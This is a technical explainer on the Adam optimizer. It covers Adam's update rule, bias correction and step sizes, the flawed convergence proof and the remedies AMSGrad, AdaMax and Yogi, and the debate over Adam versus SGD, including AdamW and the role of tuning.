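# The Adam optimizer and its place as deep learning's default

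## How Adam computes each step

Adam is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the network's output. At each step, Adam uses a measurement of the current error to make a small change to every weight. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam* and took the name from "adaptive moment estimation". It has since become the usual choice across the field, and *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the default optimizer for networks from vision models to large language models.

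### Gradient descent and its two difficulties

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. If a weight's slope is 0.02, raising that weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by 0.02 times that amount. Moving each weight in the direction opposite to its slope lowers the loss, provided the moves are small enough that the slopes stay roughly the same.

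Computing the gradient on the whole training set before every move wastes effort. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, a set of lecture slides, point out that in a redundant dataset the first half gives almost the same gradient as the second. It is better to move after the first half and measure the second half's gradient from the new position. Taken further, this leads to measuring the gradient on a small random sample, a batch, of perhaps 128 examples. The method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its plainest form is one line:

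new weight = old weight − α × gradient

The step size α, also called the learning rate, is one number that all the weights share.

Two problems arise. First, a batch is only a sample, so its gradient is noisy and may even have the wrong sign for a given weight. Second, gradients differ greatly in size from weight to weight. Hinton and colleagues note that this often happens between layers, and that the early layers of very deep networks can have tiny gradients. Because all weights share one α, a value large enough for the weights with small gradients makes the others jump back and forth across a ravine in the loss, while reducing α to stop this leaves the weights with small gradients almost where they started.

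### Momentum, AdaGrad and RMSprop

Momentum reduces the effect of noise in the gradients. The lecture slides compare the weights to a ball on the loss surface, where the gradient changes the ball's velocity instead of its position. Gradients that flip sign from batch to batch cancel out in the velocity, while small but consistent ones add up. If the velocity is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, a constant gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as fast as it would under plain SGD.

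AdaGrad deals with the differences in size. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, designed it for data in which most features are missing from most examples, as most words are missing from any one document. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients which that weight has received so far:

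step = α × g / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g²)

The weight for a common word builds up a large sum and moves little. The weight for a rare word still has a small sum when the word finally turns up, and takes a long step. (Duchi and colleagues also analyzed a version that keeps a full matrix of products between the gradients of different weights, but its cost is impractical for large models.)

AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients can only grow. If the gradient is constant, the step size shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the step number, so the 10,000th step is a hundredth the size of the first. According to the *RMSProp* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, this schedule generally suits convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl, but may not suit deep networks.

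RMSprop replaces the sum with a running average, in which old gradients fade:

mean square ← 0.9 × mean square + 0.1 × g²

RMSprop divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The textbook presents it as a repair to AdaGrad, but Hinton and colleagues, who credit it to unpublished work by Tijmen Tieleman, derive it from an older method named rprop. Rprop uses only the sign of the gradient, which works on the full dataset but fails on batches. In their example, a weight gets a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients sum to zero, so the weight should stay about where it is, but rprop moves it nine times one way and once the other, by about the same amount each time. RMSprop avoids this by dividing by a number that barely changes between neighboring batches. If that number stays at 0.3, the root mean square of the ten gradients,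 the nine steps of 1/3 in one direction cancel the single step of 3 in the other.

### The algorithm

Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, as momentum does, and a running average of the squared gradient, v, as RMSprop does. Kingma and Ba call them estimates of the first and second moments. Both start at zero, as does the step counter t. Each step then runs as follows, separately for every weight w:

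```
1.  t ← t + 1
2.  g ← gradient of the loss on the current batch
3.  m ← β1 · m + (1 − β1) · g
4.  v ← β2 · v + (1 − β2) · g²
5.  m̂ ← m / (1 − β1^t)
6.  v̂ ← v / (1 − β2^t)
7.  w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

The defaults are α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

Lines 3 and 4 update the averages m and v. The decay rates β1 and β2 set how slowly old gradients fade from these averages. With β1 = 0.9, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients, and with β2 = 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand. Lines 5 and 6 correct the bias caused by starting both averages at zero. Line 7 divides the weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, then subtracts a multiple of the result from the weight.

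The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and its exact value seldom matters. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports nearly the same results for values from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵ on a language model with 160 million weights; only 10⁻³ clearly hurt performance.

Others had already combined RMSprop with momentum, though according to the slides, momentum helped RMSprop less than it usually helps. Adam applies the same operations in a different order. RMSprop with momentum divides each gradient before averaging, so an old gradient keeps the divisor from its own step. Adam averages the raw gradients and divides the whole average by the current √v̂. RMSprop also has no bias correction. AdaGrad is the limiting case of Adam in which β1 is 0, β2 approaches 1, and α shrinks as 1/√t.

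### A worked example

The table shows Adam's steps for one weight under the default settings. The first two columns show the first step with a gradient of 0.02 and with a gradient of 20. The third column shows the second step when a gradient of −0.01 follows the 0.02.

| | Step 1, g = 0.02 | Step 1, g = 20 | Step 2, g = −0.01 after 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.002 | 2 | 0.0008 |
| v | 0.0000004 | 0.4 | 0.0000005 |
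| m̂ | 0.02 | 20 | 0.0042 |
| √v̂ | 0.02 | 20 | 0.0158 |
| m̂ / √v̂ | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Length of step | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00027 |

On step 1, Adam lowers the weight by 0.001 whether the gradient is 0.02 or 20. Plain SGD with the same α would lower it by 0.00002 or 0.02, respectively. On step 2, the gradient is negative, which on its own would raise the weight, but the average is still positive, so the weight falls by about a quarter as much as on step 1. If the second gradient had also been 0.02, the weight would have fallen by another 0.001.

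Without the bias corrections in lines 5 and 6, step 1 would use m = 0.002 and √v ≈ 0.00063 directly. Their ratio is about 3.2, so the weight would move by about 0.0032, more than three times as far as with the corrections.

### Bias correction

That overshoot comes from starting at zero. Written out in full, v after t steps is a weighted sum of all the squared gradients so far:

v = (1 − β2) × (g² + β2 · (previous g²) + β2² · (the g² before that) + …)

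The weights in this sum form a geometric series and add up to 1 − β2^t, which is less than 1. If the squared gradient has a steady expected value S, the expected value of v is S × (1 − β2^t), which is a thousandth of S after one step with the default β2. Dividing v by 1 − β2^t brings its expected value back to S, and m is divided by 1 − β1^t for the same reason. Without these corrections, m would start at a tenth of its proper size and √v at about a thirtieth, so m/√v would be too large.

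Kingma and Ba tested Adam's bias correction on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and then regenerates the data from it. The network had one hidden layer of 500 units and a code of 50 numbers. They varied β1 between 0 and 0.9, β2 from 0.99 to 0.9999 and α from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and compared the loss with and without correction after 10 and 100 passes through the data. Without correction, values of β2 close to 1 made training unstable, especially during the first few passes. The best results came from combining correction with a β2 near 1.

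The derivation assumes that the gradient's expected size stays steady. Kingma and Ba allow for drift with an error term, which they argue stays small because old gradients receive little weight. In *Simplifying Adam*, Laing and Orvieto (2025) argue that the assumption usually fails in the first steps, when the correction matters, because moving through a complicated loss surface changes the gradient. They prefer to merge lines 5 and 6 into one multiplier on the step size, √(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t). At the defaults, this multiplier starts at 0.32, dips to 0.15 around step 12 and climbs to 0.8 by step 1,000. It acts as a warm-up, a period of shorter steps at the start of training, which many practitioners program separately anyway.

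Laing and Orvieto then trained a language model with 160 million weights, with and without the correction. When they used a warm-up followed by a gradual decline in α, the best result was the same either way, though at the default decay rates the uncorrected version was more sensitive to the choice of α. With a constant α and the default decay rates, removing the correction made the results worse. Their image models showed no qualitative difference in any setting. The correction therefore seems useful mostly when α has no schedule, and its benefit seems to come more from the shorter early steps than from more accurate moment estimates.

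### What sets the length of a step

In the worked example, gradients of 0.02 and 20 gave equal steps because multiplying every gradient by a positive constant c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, which cancels in the ratio (apart from the tiny ε). A weight in an early layer with very small gradients can therefore move as fast as one in the last layer, with no need to set a separate step size for each.

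The cancellation is exact only if the factor is constant over time. When gradients grow or shrink during training, m adjusts sooner than v, and the ratio shifts in the meantime. *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) shows mathematically that this lag vanishes only when the two decay rates are equal. Adam also does not correct imbalances within a batch. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes training on three data sources with different numerical scales, using a scale-sensitive loss. The source with the largest numbers converged first and the one with the smallest last under both SGD and Adam, although Adam compressed the whole spread into about the first 150 steps. The order persisted because Adam receives only the combined gradient, in which the large-scale source already dominates.

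Kingma and Ba also argue that α approximately bounds the length of a step, which makes α easier to choose. If a weight starts near 0 and its good values probably lie within 1 of that starting point, it can reach them in about a thousand steps with an α of 0.001.

The learning rate α only approximately limits the length of Adam's steps. Steps can also exceed the upper bound given in *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, α × (1 − β1) / √(1 − β2), which is 3.16α at the defaults. According to the paper, a step gets that long only when the gradient has been zero at every previous step. But suppose the gradient has been zero for thousands of steps, then takes a new value and stays there. The first step is 3.16α, but m adjusts much faster than v, so the second step is 4.2α and the twelfth about 6.6α. In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, Gould and Tanaka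 (2024) derived a looser bound for an idealized Adam with very small steps, which gives about 7.5α at the defaults. The longest steps they measured in a transformer of 30 million weights stayed within this bound. When they set β1 far enough above β2, the steps grew exponentially, as the theory predicted.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, likewise note that single steps can easily exceed α, and bound the average step instead. They also prove that no step exceeds α when β1 = β2. This holds because m̂ then averages the gradients and v̂ averages their squares with the same weights, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

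Steps shorter than α are the common case, because gradients disagree. In the example, +0.02 followed by −0.01 nearly emptied the numerator, while the denominator, built from squares, could not cancel. An early analysis by Lukas Balles and Philipp Hennig, *Dissecting Adam* (2017), splits the update accordingly: the sign of the gradient sets the direction, and an estimate of its relative variance sets the length. Orvieto and Gower make this precise for equal decay rates, where, leaving out ε and the bias correction,

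m / √v = sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)

and σ² = v − m² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. If the noise σ is as large as the average gradient, the step is 0.71α. If it is three times as large, the step is 0.32α. Near a minimum the true slope fades while the noise from batch to batch remains, so the steps tend to shrink without any instruction to do so. Kingma and Ba call this a form of automatic annealing.

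Orvieto and Gower compared Adam with Signum, which takes the sign of m and always moves by the full α, by training language models of 160 million weights. They tuned both carefully and measured perplexity, a transformed loss for which lower is better. Adam reached 21.86 and Signum 23.23, and Adam needed only three quarters of the training budget to match Signum. RMSprop without momentum reached 27.04. Averaging the gradients therefore accounts for a good deal of Adam's performance in this setting, and shortening the steps when the gradients are inconsistent adds a smaller but useful amount.

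### Memory

Adam stores two extra numbers, m and v, for every weight, while SGD with momentum stores one and plain SGD stores none. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes per number, that adds 8 gigabytes to the 4 needed for the weights themselves. In 2014, Kingma and Ba listed the low memory requirement among Adam's advantages. For very large models, however, the extra memory is a real problem, and researchers have looked for ways to compress m and v. Zhou and colleagues, working with equal decay rates, replaced v with a rescaled version of the ratio σ²/m² and rounded it to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. Training went nearly as well as with full precision, but they simulated the rounding inside ordinary 32-bit numbers, so they did not measure any actual memory saving.

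### The experiments in the original paper

In their other tests, Kingma and Ba compared Adam with the optimizers then in use on small problems. Each optimizer started from the same initial weights and used the best settings found in a dense search. The image tasks used a batch size of 128.

Kingma and Ba first tested Adam on logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a convex loss, so no method could get stuck in a poor local minimum. The model classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using their 784 pixel values. To match the paper's convergence theorem, Kingma and Ba decreased the step size α in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. Adam did about as well as SGD with momentum, and both were faster than AdaGrad. The next test used IMDB film reviews, each represented by which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained. Most entries in this representation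 are zero, the situation for which Duchi and colleagues built AdaGrad. AdaGrad beat SGD with momentum by a wide margin, with and without dropout (randomly blanking half the inputs during training), and Adam kept pace with AdaGrad. These results support Adam's main selling point in 2014, since each older method did badly on one of the problems and Adam matched the better one on both.

Kingma and Ba next trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, again on MNIST. With dropout, Adam lowered the training loss faster than the other first-order methods. In a test without dropout, they compared Adam with the sum-of-functions optimizer, which estimates the curvature of the loss. Adam made faster progress both per step and in wall-clock time. The sum-of-functions optimizer took five to ten times as long per step, needed memory in proportion to the number of batches, and failed to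 converge when dropout made the loss random.

Adam's results were weakest on the convolutional network. Such networks apply the same small filters across a whole image. Their gradients differ greatly in size from layer to layer, which should favor Adam. Kingma and Ba trained a network with three convolutional stages and a final layer of 1,000 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Adam and AdaGrad both cut the loss quickly during the first three passes through the data. Over 45 passes, Adam and SGD with momentum moved well ahead of AdaGrad, but Adam was only marginally better than SGD.

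Kingma and Ba found that v had shrunk toward zero after a few passes, until ε dominated the denominator. For any weight where that happens, line 7 reduces to w − (α/ε) · m̂, which is SGD with momentum at a fixed step size. This may be why Adam and SGD with momentum finished so close together. Kingma and Ba's own explanation is that v described the loss surface poorly in this network, and that most of the speed-up came from averaging out the noise with m. They wrote that Adam still adapted the step size for each layer, so nobody had to pick it by hand.

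The published curves for these models all plot loss during training, so they do not establish how well the trained networks would perform on new data.

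## Whether Adam converges: AdaMax, AMSGrad and Yogi

Kingma and Ba supported their experiments with a proof that Adam converges on convex problems. The proof contains an error, and the theorem is false because Adam settles at the worst allowed point on some very simple convex problems. Researchers have since proposed several changes to Adam's denominator that avoid this failure.

### Regret and the original claim

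The theorem belongs to online convex optimization, a framework that treats training as a series of rounds. In round t, the optimizer picks a point x_t, then learns the loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). For a neural network, x_t would be the weights and f_t the loss on the next batch. The losses can vary arbitrarily from round to round, so the framework doesn't ask for a low loss. It asks how much worse the optimizer did than the best single point, x*, which one can identify only in hindsight. The difference is the regret:

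R(T) = [f₁(x₁) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [f₁(x*) + … + f_T(x*)]

An optimizer converges in this sense if its average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero.

Kingma and Ba assumed convex losses, bounded gradients and parameter values that stay within a bounded distance of each other. They let the step size fall as α/√t and β1 shrink toward zero during training, and required β1² to be less than √β2. They claimed that under these conditions Adam's regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step falls at least as fast as 1/√T. This would match the best known bound for general convex problems.

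### The error in the proof

The proof follows the squared distance between x_t and x*. For a single weight, and leaving out the terms that come from momentum, the update rule gives

regret in round t ≤ (√v_t / 2α_t) × [(x_t − x*)² − (x_{t+1} − x*)²] + a small term

Summed over all rounds, each squared distance appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is (x_t − x*)² multiplied by half of

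√v_t/α_t − √v_{t−1}/α_{t−1}

Kingma and Ba replaced every squared distance with its largest possible value, D². The sum then simplifies to D²√v_T/(2α_T), which grows as √T because α_T = α/√T. But this gives a valid upper bound only if the differences between successive values of √v/α are never negative. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper, pointed out that Adam does not guarantee this. SGD has no v, so its ratio is just 1/α, which rises as α falls. AdaGrad's ratio never falls either, because its sum of squares never shrinks. Adam's v is a running average that gives old gradients less and less weight, so it can drop much faster than α does, which makes the ratio fall.

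### A counterexample

Reddi and colleagues then showed that the gap matters, using an example with one weight confined to the interval from −1 to 1. Any step that would leave the interval stops at its edge. The losses are linear, and therefore convex, with slopes that repeat in the order C, −1, −1. If C = 3, the slopes in each cycle add up to +1, so the best constant value for the weight is −1.

Suppose β1 = 0, which makes Adam equivalent to RMSprop, and β2 = 0.1. After a few cycles, v settles into a repeating pattern. The table shows Adam's resulting moves and those of two remedies.

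| Slope | √v, β2 = 0.1 | Adam's move | Move with the largest v so far | Adam's move, β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05α | −1.05α | −1.57α |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76α | +0.35α | +0.52α |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97α | +0.35α | +0.52α |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68α | −0.35α | −0.52α |

With β2 = 0.1, Adam divides the large slope by a large number and the small slopes by small ones. All three moves are therefore roughly α in size, and the two in the wrong direction outweigh the one in the right direction. The weight drifts to +1 and stays near it. The loss there is 1 per three-round cycle, whereas a weight of −1 would give a loss of −1, so the average regret stays near 2/3 per round forever. Shrinking α slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

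The fourth column divides by the square root of 8.21, the largest v so far. The small slopes then produce small moves, and the weight goes to −1. Raising β2 to 0.999 also works here, because v then hardly changes within a cycle and Adam divides all three slopes by about 1.91, which keeps their proportions.

However, a large β2 only postpones the problem. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The defaults, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, satisfy this condition because √0.999 is about 0.9995. The construction uses a slope of C once every C rounds and −1 otherwise, with C so large that the effect of one large gradient on v has mostly decayed before the next arrives. At the defaults, their proof requires a C above 42,000, though a smaller value might be enough. They also proved a version in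 which the slopes come in random order, and showed that no constant ε rules out such failures. Letting β1 decrease, as Kingma and Ba's theorem required, does not rule them out either.

These problems are contrived, but they reflect a practical concern of Reddi and colleagues. In some applications, a few rare batches give large, informative gradients, and Adam scales these gradients down while the more common small ones keep their influence.

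### Three other denominators

Kingma and Ba had already proposed one alternative, AdaMax, in the original paper, before anyone had found the error. It starts by replacing the square in Adam's v with a general power p:

v ← β2^p · v + (1 − β2^p) · |g|^p, then divide by v^(1/p)

Written out over all past gradients, the divisor is

(1 − β2^p)^(1/p) × [ |g_t|^p + (β2·|g_{t−1}|)^p + (β2²·|g_{t−2}|)^p + … ]^(1/p)

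As p grows, the first factor tends to 1, because β2^p vanishes. In the second factor the largest term swamps the rest, so the p-th root tends to that term. The limit is a maximum in which older gradients count for less, and one line of code computes it:

u ← max(β2 · u, |g|)

AdaMax divides the bias-corrected m by u. Starting u at zero introduces no bias, so u needs no correction. Steps stay within about α. But u is a decaying maximum, so if only small gradients follow a spike, it halves in about 700 steps with β2 = 0.999.

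AMSGrad, the remedy that Reddi and colleagues proposed, uses a maximum that never decays. It updates v as Adam does, but divides m by the square root of the largest v so far. Since that maximum cannot fall, √v/α cannot fall either, and this repairs the broken step in the proof. The price is one more stored number per weight, and an isolated huge gradient can shorten a weight's steps for the rest of training. (Reddi and colleagues also considered raising β2 over time. With β2 = 1 − 1/t, v becomes the plain average of all squared gradients, and the method is essentially AdaGrad with momentum.)

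Yogi lets v fall, but slowly. Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, rewrote Adam's update of v as a correction to the old value and then changed the size of that correction:

Adam: v ← v − (1 − β2) · (v − g²)

Yogi: v ← v − (1 − β2) · sign(v − g²) · g²

Suppose v is 1 and the gradients drop to 0.01. Adam's v loses about 0.1% per step, so after 1,000 steps it has fallen to 0.37 and the effective step size α/√v has risen by 65%. Yogi subtracts only a ten-millionth per step, so after 1,000 steps v is still 0.9999. When gradients grow, Yogi raises v at least as fast as Adam.

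The next table applies each rule to the slopes 3, −1, −1, again with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1. The drift should be negative.

| Optimizer | Stored quantity | Divisor | Drift per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g² | √v | +0.68α |
| AdaMax | u ← max(β2·u, \|g\|) | u | +1.00α |
| AMSGrad | v as in Adam; v_max ← max(v_max, v) | √v_max | −0.35α |
| Yogi | v ← v − (1 − β2)·sign(v − g²)·g² | √v | −0.26α on average |

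AdaMax does worse than Adam here because u falls from 3 to 1 immediately after the large slope, so all three moves are exactly α long. Yogi's v continues to vary between about 1 and 16, but every cycle still moves the weight in the right direction.

### Evidence for Yogi

Zaheer and colleagues analyzed non-convex losses. Finding the global minimum of such a loss is generally infeasible, so they asked only whether the gradient becomes small. For Yogi with β1 = 0, a constant step size and a batch size of b, the expected squared gradient norm after T steps is at most a constant times (1/T + 1/b). Longer training shrinks only the 1/T term, so reducing the bound beyond that requires larger batches.

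The paper that introduced Yogi proves the same convergence bound for Adam, so this theory gives no reason to prefer Yogi. The proof also requires 1 − β2 to be no more than ε²/(16G²), where G bounds the size of any gradient component. With β2 = 0.999 and the paper's recommended ε of 10⁻³, this condition holds only if no component is larger than 0.008 in size.

The case for Yogi is experimental. Zaheer and colleagues tuned only its learning rate and β2, and report that it performed as well as or better than heavily tuned versions of Adam and the best published results on language and vision tasks. On an autoencoder with 2.8 million weights, trained on MNIST digits, Yogi reached a much better final result than Adam did with ε set to either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻³.

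It is harder to say how much of this comes from the new rule for v, because Yogi also started v from the squared gradient on a large batch instead of from zero. Zaheer and colleagues also found that a larger ε almost always helped, but that finding did not hold for Adam on Orvieto and Gower's language model.

### AMSGrad in practice, and a second faulty proof

Reddi and colleagues first compared Adam and AMSGrad on an enlarged version of their example, with a slope of 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, Adam went to +1, the worst point, and AMSGrad went to −1, the best.

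They then tested both methods on ordinary classification tasks, choosing α and β2 for each by grid search. In logistic regression on MNIST, AMSGrad reached lower training and test loss than Adam and was less sensitive to its settings. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its training loss was considerably lower than Adam's, and its test loss was also lower. Reddi and colleagues called this study preliminary, and its models were small even for 2018.

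AMSGrad's proof also needed repair. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found a mistake carried over from Kingma and Ba. When β1 changes over time, each term in the sum of squared-distance changes is multiplied by 1/(1 − β1), using that round's β1. Reddi and colleagues had replaced all these factors with the largest one. This gives an upper bound for positive terms but not for negative ones, and Tran and Le showed that both occur within the first two steps of the 1,010 and −10 example.

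Tran and Le offered two fixes. One is a new bound for AMSGrad that covers two particular schedules for β1. The other is a modified optimizer, AdamX, which rescales the stored maximum whenever β1 changes. They posted their paper on April 7, 2019. Twelve days later, Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof that preserved AMSGrad's guarantee, with a larger constant.

Both proofs let β1 shrink over time, but practitioners usually hold it fixed. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that work from 2020 closed that gap for β1 < √β2. They add that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite its weaker theory. If AMSGrad's early gains had carried over reliably to large models, more people would probably have switched, since the change takes one line of code.

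### Choosing the problem first, or the decay rates

Reddi and colleagues fix β1 and β2 first, then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings. Practitioners start with a problem and can adjust the settings to suit it. Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyzed this case in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* and proved that once the problem is fixed, some choice of β1 and β2 makes unmodified Adam converge.

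The required β2 may be extremely close to 1. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows that, for a dataset split into n batches, it is sufficient for 1 − β2 to be at most of the order of (1 − β1ⁿ)/n^5.5. For n = 1,000, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ times a constant that depends on the problem, while the default value of 1 − β2 is 0.001. Adam may well converge under much milder conditions, but this proof does not cover the settings people use.

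Reddi and colleagues had left open the case β1 ≥ √β2, and the slopes in their counterexample had to grow without limit as the decay rates approached 1. Heilman and Mohanty showed that Adam can fail to converge for every fixed β1 and β2 below 1 with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is small and positive, so no slope is larger than 3.

Their argument starts with δ = 0. The three slopes then sum to zero, and so do the three values of m over a cycle. But v is always largest just after the slope of 2, which is also the only time m is positive. Adam therefore divides the positive m by a larger number than it divides the two negative ones, and the weight drifts toward +1. If δ is positive but small enough, the weight still drifts toward +1, even though −1 is now the best point. The average regret tends to 2δ/3.

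How small δ must be depends on the decay rates. Heilman and Mohanty's formulas for the settled m and v imply that at Adam's defaults, the drift is wrong only for δ below about 0.00005. The average regret in this example is then at most about 0.000035 per round. With β2 = 0.95, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 and Meta for Llama 2, the limit on δ is about 0.0027 and the average regret is at most 0.0018. Adam does fail by the definition, but its average regret in this example is very small at realistic settings.

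The same slopes also make several relatives of Adam fail, including AdaMax, as well as Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. With a single weight, Muon moves it by α in a direction set by the sign of m, which gives one step in the right direction and two in the wrong one. For AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly at each step, Heilman and Mohanty moved the interval to [−4, −2], so that the shrinkage also pulls the weight toward the wrong end. Adam fails in the same way when the slopes are drawn at random with the same frequencies instead of in a repeating order. The argument does not extend in any simple way to AMSGrad or AdaGrad, whose denominators retain the effect of past slopes for longer.

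The positive and negative theorems do not conflict. Each problem that Zhang and colleagues consider has decay rates that work, but no single pair of decay rates works for every problem. The three-slope example illustrates both results. With β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and δ = 0.00003, Adam goes to the wrong end. Raising β2 to 0.9999 sends it to the correct end, but Adam fails again with the new setting if δ is made still smaller.

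Neither theorem comes close to describing a real network. In the counterexamples, the gradients do not depend on the weight, so they give no indication that the weight has moved the wrong way. A network's gradients change as its weights move, its loss is not convex, and training stops after a finite number of steps. The positive theorem depends on constants that nobody knows for a large network, and a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss.

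Heilman and Mohanty cite a result from Dereich, Do and colleagues that is somewhat closer to ordinary training: on bowl-shaped quadratic losses with randomly drawn data, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. With skewed data, Adam again gives rare large gradients too little weight. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all trained successfully with Adam or AdamW, at decay rates for which Heilman and Mohanty's counterexamples exist.

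## Adam compared with SGD on test accuracy and training loss

One optimizer can beat another by reaching a lower training loss or by producing a network that does better on new data. The optimizer that reaches the lower training loss may not produce the better network, because a network with more weights than training examples can fit them in many ways, and some fits carry over to new data better than others. In the late 2010s, researchers mostly argued over whether Adam did worse than SGD on new data. The later debate is about training loss, where Adam has a large lead over SGD on most language models.

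### The case against Adam on unseen data

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a classification problem that SGD solves perfectly and Adam fails. The model is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign. Suppose 60 of 100 training examples are positive and 40 negative. Both optimizers start from zero and fit all 100 examples exactly, with these weights:

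| Feature | Weight under SGD | Weight under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| The label itself, +1 or −1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Two features that always equal 1 | 0.01 each | 0.25 each |
| Features unique to one example (one if it is positive, five if negative) | 0.008 or −0.012 each | 0.25 or −0.25 each |

Only the first three features affect a new example's score. Adam's weights give a positive example a score of 0.75 and a negative one 0.25, so the model classifies every new example as positive. SGD's weights give about 0.99 and −0.94, so that model classifies both correctly.

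This happens because Adam divides by gradient size. At the start, the gradient for the label feature is 100 times as large as that for a feature that occurs in one example. Adam removes this difference, which SGD keeps, so Adam gives useless features as much weight as the useful one. AdaGrad and RMSprop find the same solution as Adam. The analysis leaves out ε, which later turned out to matter.

Wilson and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, five times each. On CIFAR-10, SGD without momentum reached a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSprop, the best of the adaptive methods. On a model that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, with RMSprop close behind. On one sentence parser, Adam reached its best development score of 91.11 after 6 passes through the data. SGD took 18 passes to reach that score but peaked higher, at 91.24. On the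 other parser, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data.

The second parser gives the clearest evidence that the adaptive methods generalize poorly. The difference on the first parser is tiny, and on CIFAR-10 the adaptive methods also did worse on the training data, so poorer optimization explains part of their worse test results.

### Weight decay and AdamW

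Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, traced part of Adam's deficit to how software libraries implemented weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages the network from fitting its training set with large weights. The libraries did this indirectly, by adding a penalty of λ′/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The penalty adds λ′w to each weight's gradient. For plain SGD, the result is the same as direct shrinkage:

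w ← w − α · (g + λ′w) = (1 − αλ′) · w − α · g

Under Adam, the penalty's gradient passes through m and v along with everything else:

g ← g + λ′w, then w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and λ′ = 0.001. The penalty adds 0.0005 to each gradient. Adam divides that by about 1 for the first weight and by about 0.01 for the second, so the second shrinks about 100 times as fast. Weights with large gradients hardly decay at all. AdamW keeps the penalty out of m and v and shrinks the weights directly:

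w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − λw

Every weight now loses the same fraction λ per step. (When α follows a schedule, Loshchilov and Hutter scale both terms by it.)

Loshchilov and Hutter tested AdamW on residual networks, a type of convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. On CIFAR-10, Adam's best results with the old penalty were about the same as with no penalty. AdamW cut test error by 15% relative to Adam, both on CIFAR-10 and on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It often reached a lower training loss too, but its test error was also lower at equal training loss, so part of the gain came from better generalization. AdamW's best CIFAR-10 results rivaled those of SGD. It was also easier to tune than Adam, because the best λ depended much less on α. These were all image tasks, and Loshchilov and Hutter asked for tests on a wider range.

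### Unequal tuning

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that, since Adam can imitate SGD with momentum if ε is large enough, a thorough enough search over Adam's settings can never end with a worse result than SGD's. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the step size and its decay, and left everything else at the defaults.

Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with the original code. When they tuned only the initial step size, Adam and RMSprop did worse, as in the original comparison. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In their own set-up, tuning the step-size schedule alone removed the difference. Across their main tasks, no optimizer did worse than one it could simulate.

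This sometimes required extreme values of ε. The best settings spanned ten orders of magnitude over four tasks, and the best ImageNet result came from NAdam, a close relative of Adam, with ε = 9,475. With ε that large, the method barely adapts its step sizes to individual parameters. So this reply shows that Adam does at least as well as SGD on images after an extensive search over its settings, but it doesn't show that Adam generalizes as well at its defaults. The study also used one batch size per task, and Choi and colleagues warned that differences between optimizers can grow with batch size.

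### Why the debate moved to training loss

A language model trains on so much text that it sees most of it only once, so it has little chance to lower its training loss by memorizing. Its training loss is therefore close to its loss on unseen text, and the optimizer that reaches a lower training loss will usually also do better on new text.

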